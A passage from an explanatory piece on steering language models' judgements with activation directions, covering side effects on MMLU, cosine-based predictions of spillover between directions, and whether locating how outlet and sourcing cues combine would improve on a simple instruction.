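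However, steering against a trait could also lower a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, especially when the steering was strong. Adding the trait's direction during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards worked better. Because the added direction already supplied the trait, the weights needed to change less towards it to fit the training data. The models therefore acquired less of the trait and kept more of their general ability.

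### Whether steering needs a map of the model

These experiments make a reasonable case that researchers can steer a model's judgements without first locating them. Researchers need examples, a direction and a way to measure the result. Hase and colleagues' work suggests that knowing where a model stores something may not help them choose a layer. They can also measure side effects with a test such as MMLU or with neutral sentences.

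The objection is that such tests detect only the side effects they cover. Sadeghi and Becker warn that two directions with the same effect on neutral text may disrupt a particular task to different degrees. An operator who makes a model rate news as less credible might not think to check whether it also rates patients' descriptions of their symptoms as less credible.

Researchers can predict some side effects from the angles between directions. A push of α along one direction moves the vector by α times the cosine along another. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.017, so a push of 50 along a credibility direction would move an unrelated judgement by less than 1. If credibility and formality had a cosine of 0.3, the same push would move formality by 15. Researchers can calculate this without identifying a circuit, but only for properties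 whose directions they already know. The calculation doesn't show whether later layers would respond to the movement.

The best reason to locate the parts of a judgement is to change the weight of one cue. Information about the outlet starts at the masthead, while information about sourcing starts elsewhere on the page. If researchers knew how each travels to the last token, they could weaken the outlet's signal before the two combine. Liao and Cao's last-token patching doesn't show the routes they take.

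A good test would be to weaken the outlet's signal on every page, from reputable outlets and tabloids. The gap between outlets should shrink, while good sourcing should still add about 3.3 points. The one-sentence instruction already closes most of the gap without any knowledge of the model's internals, but it also changes how much sourcing counts. A localised intervention would be worth the effort only if it reduced the gap by a similar amount without changing the effect of sourcing.
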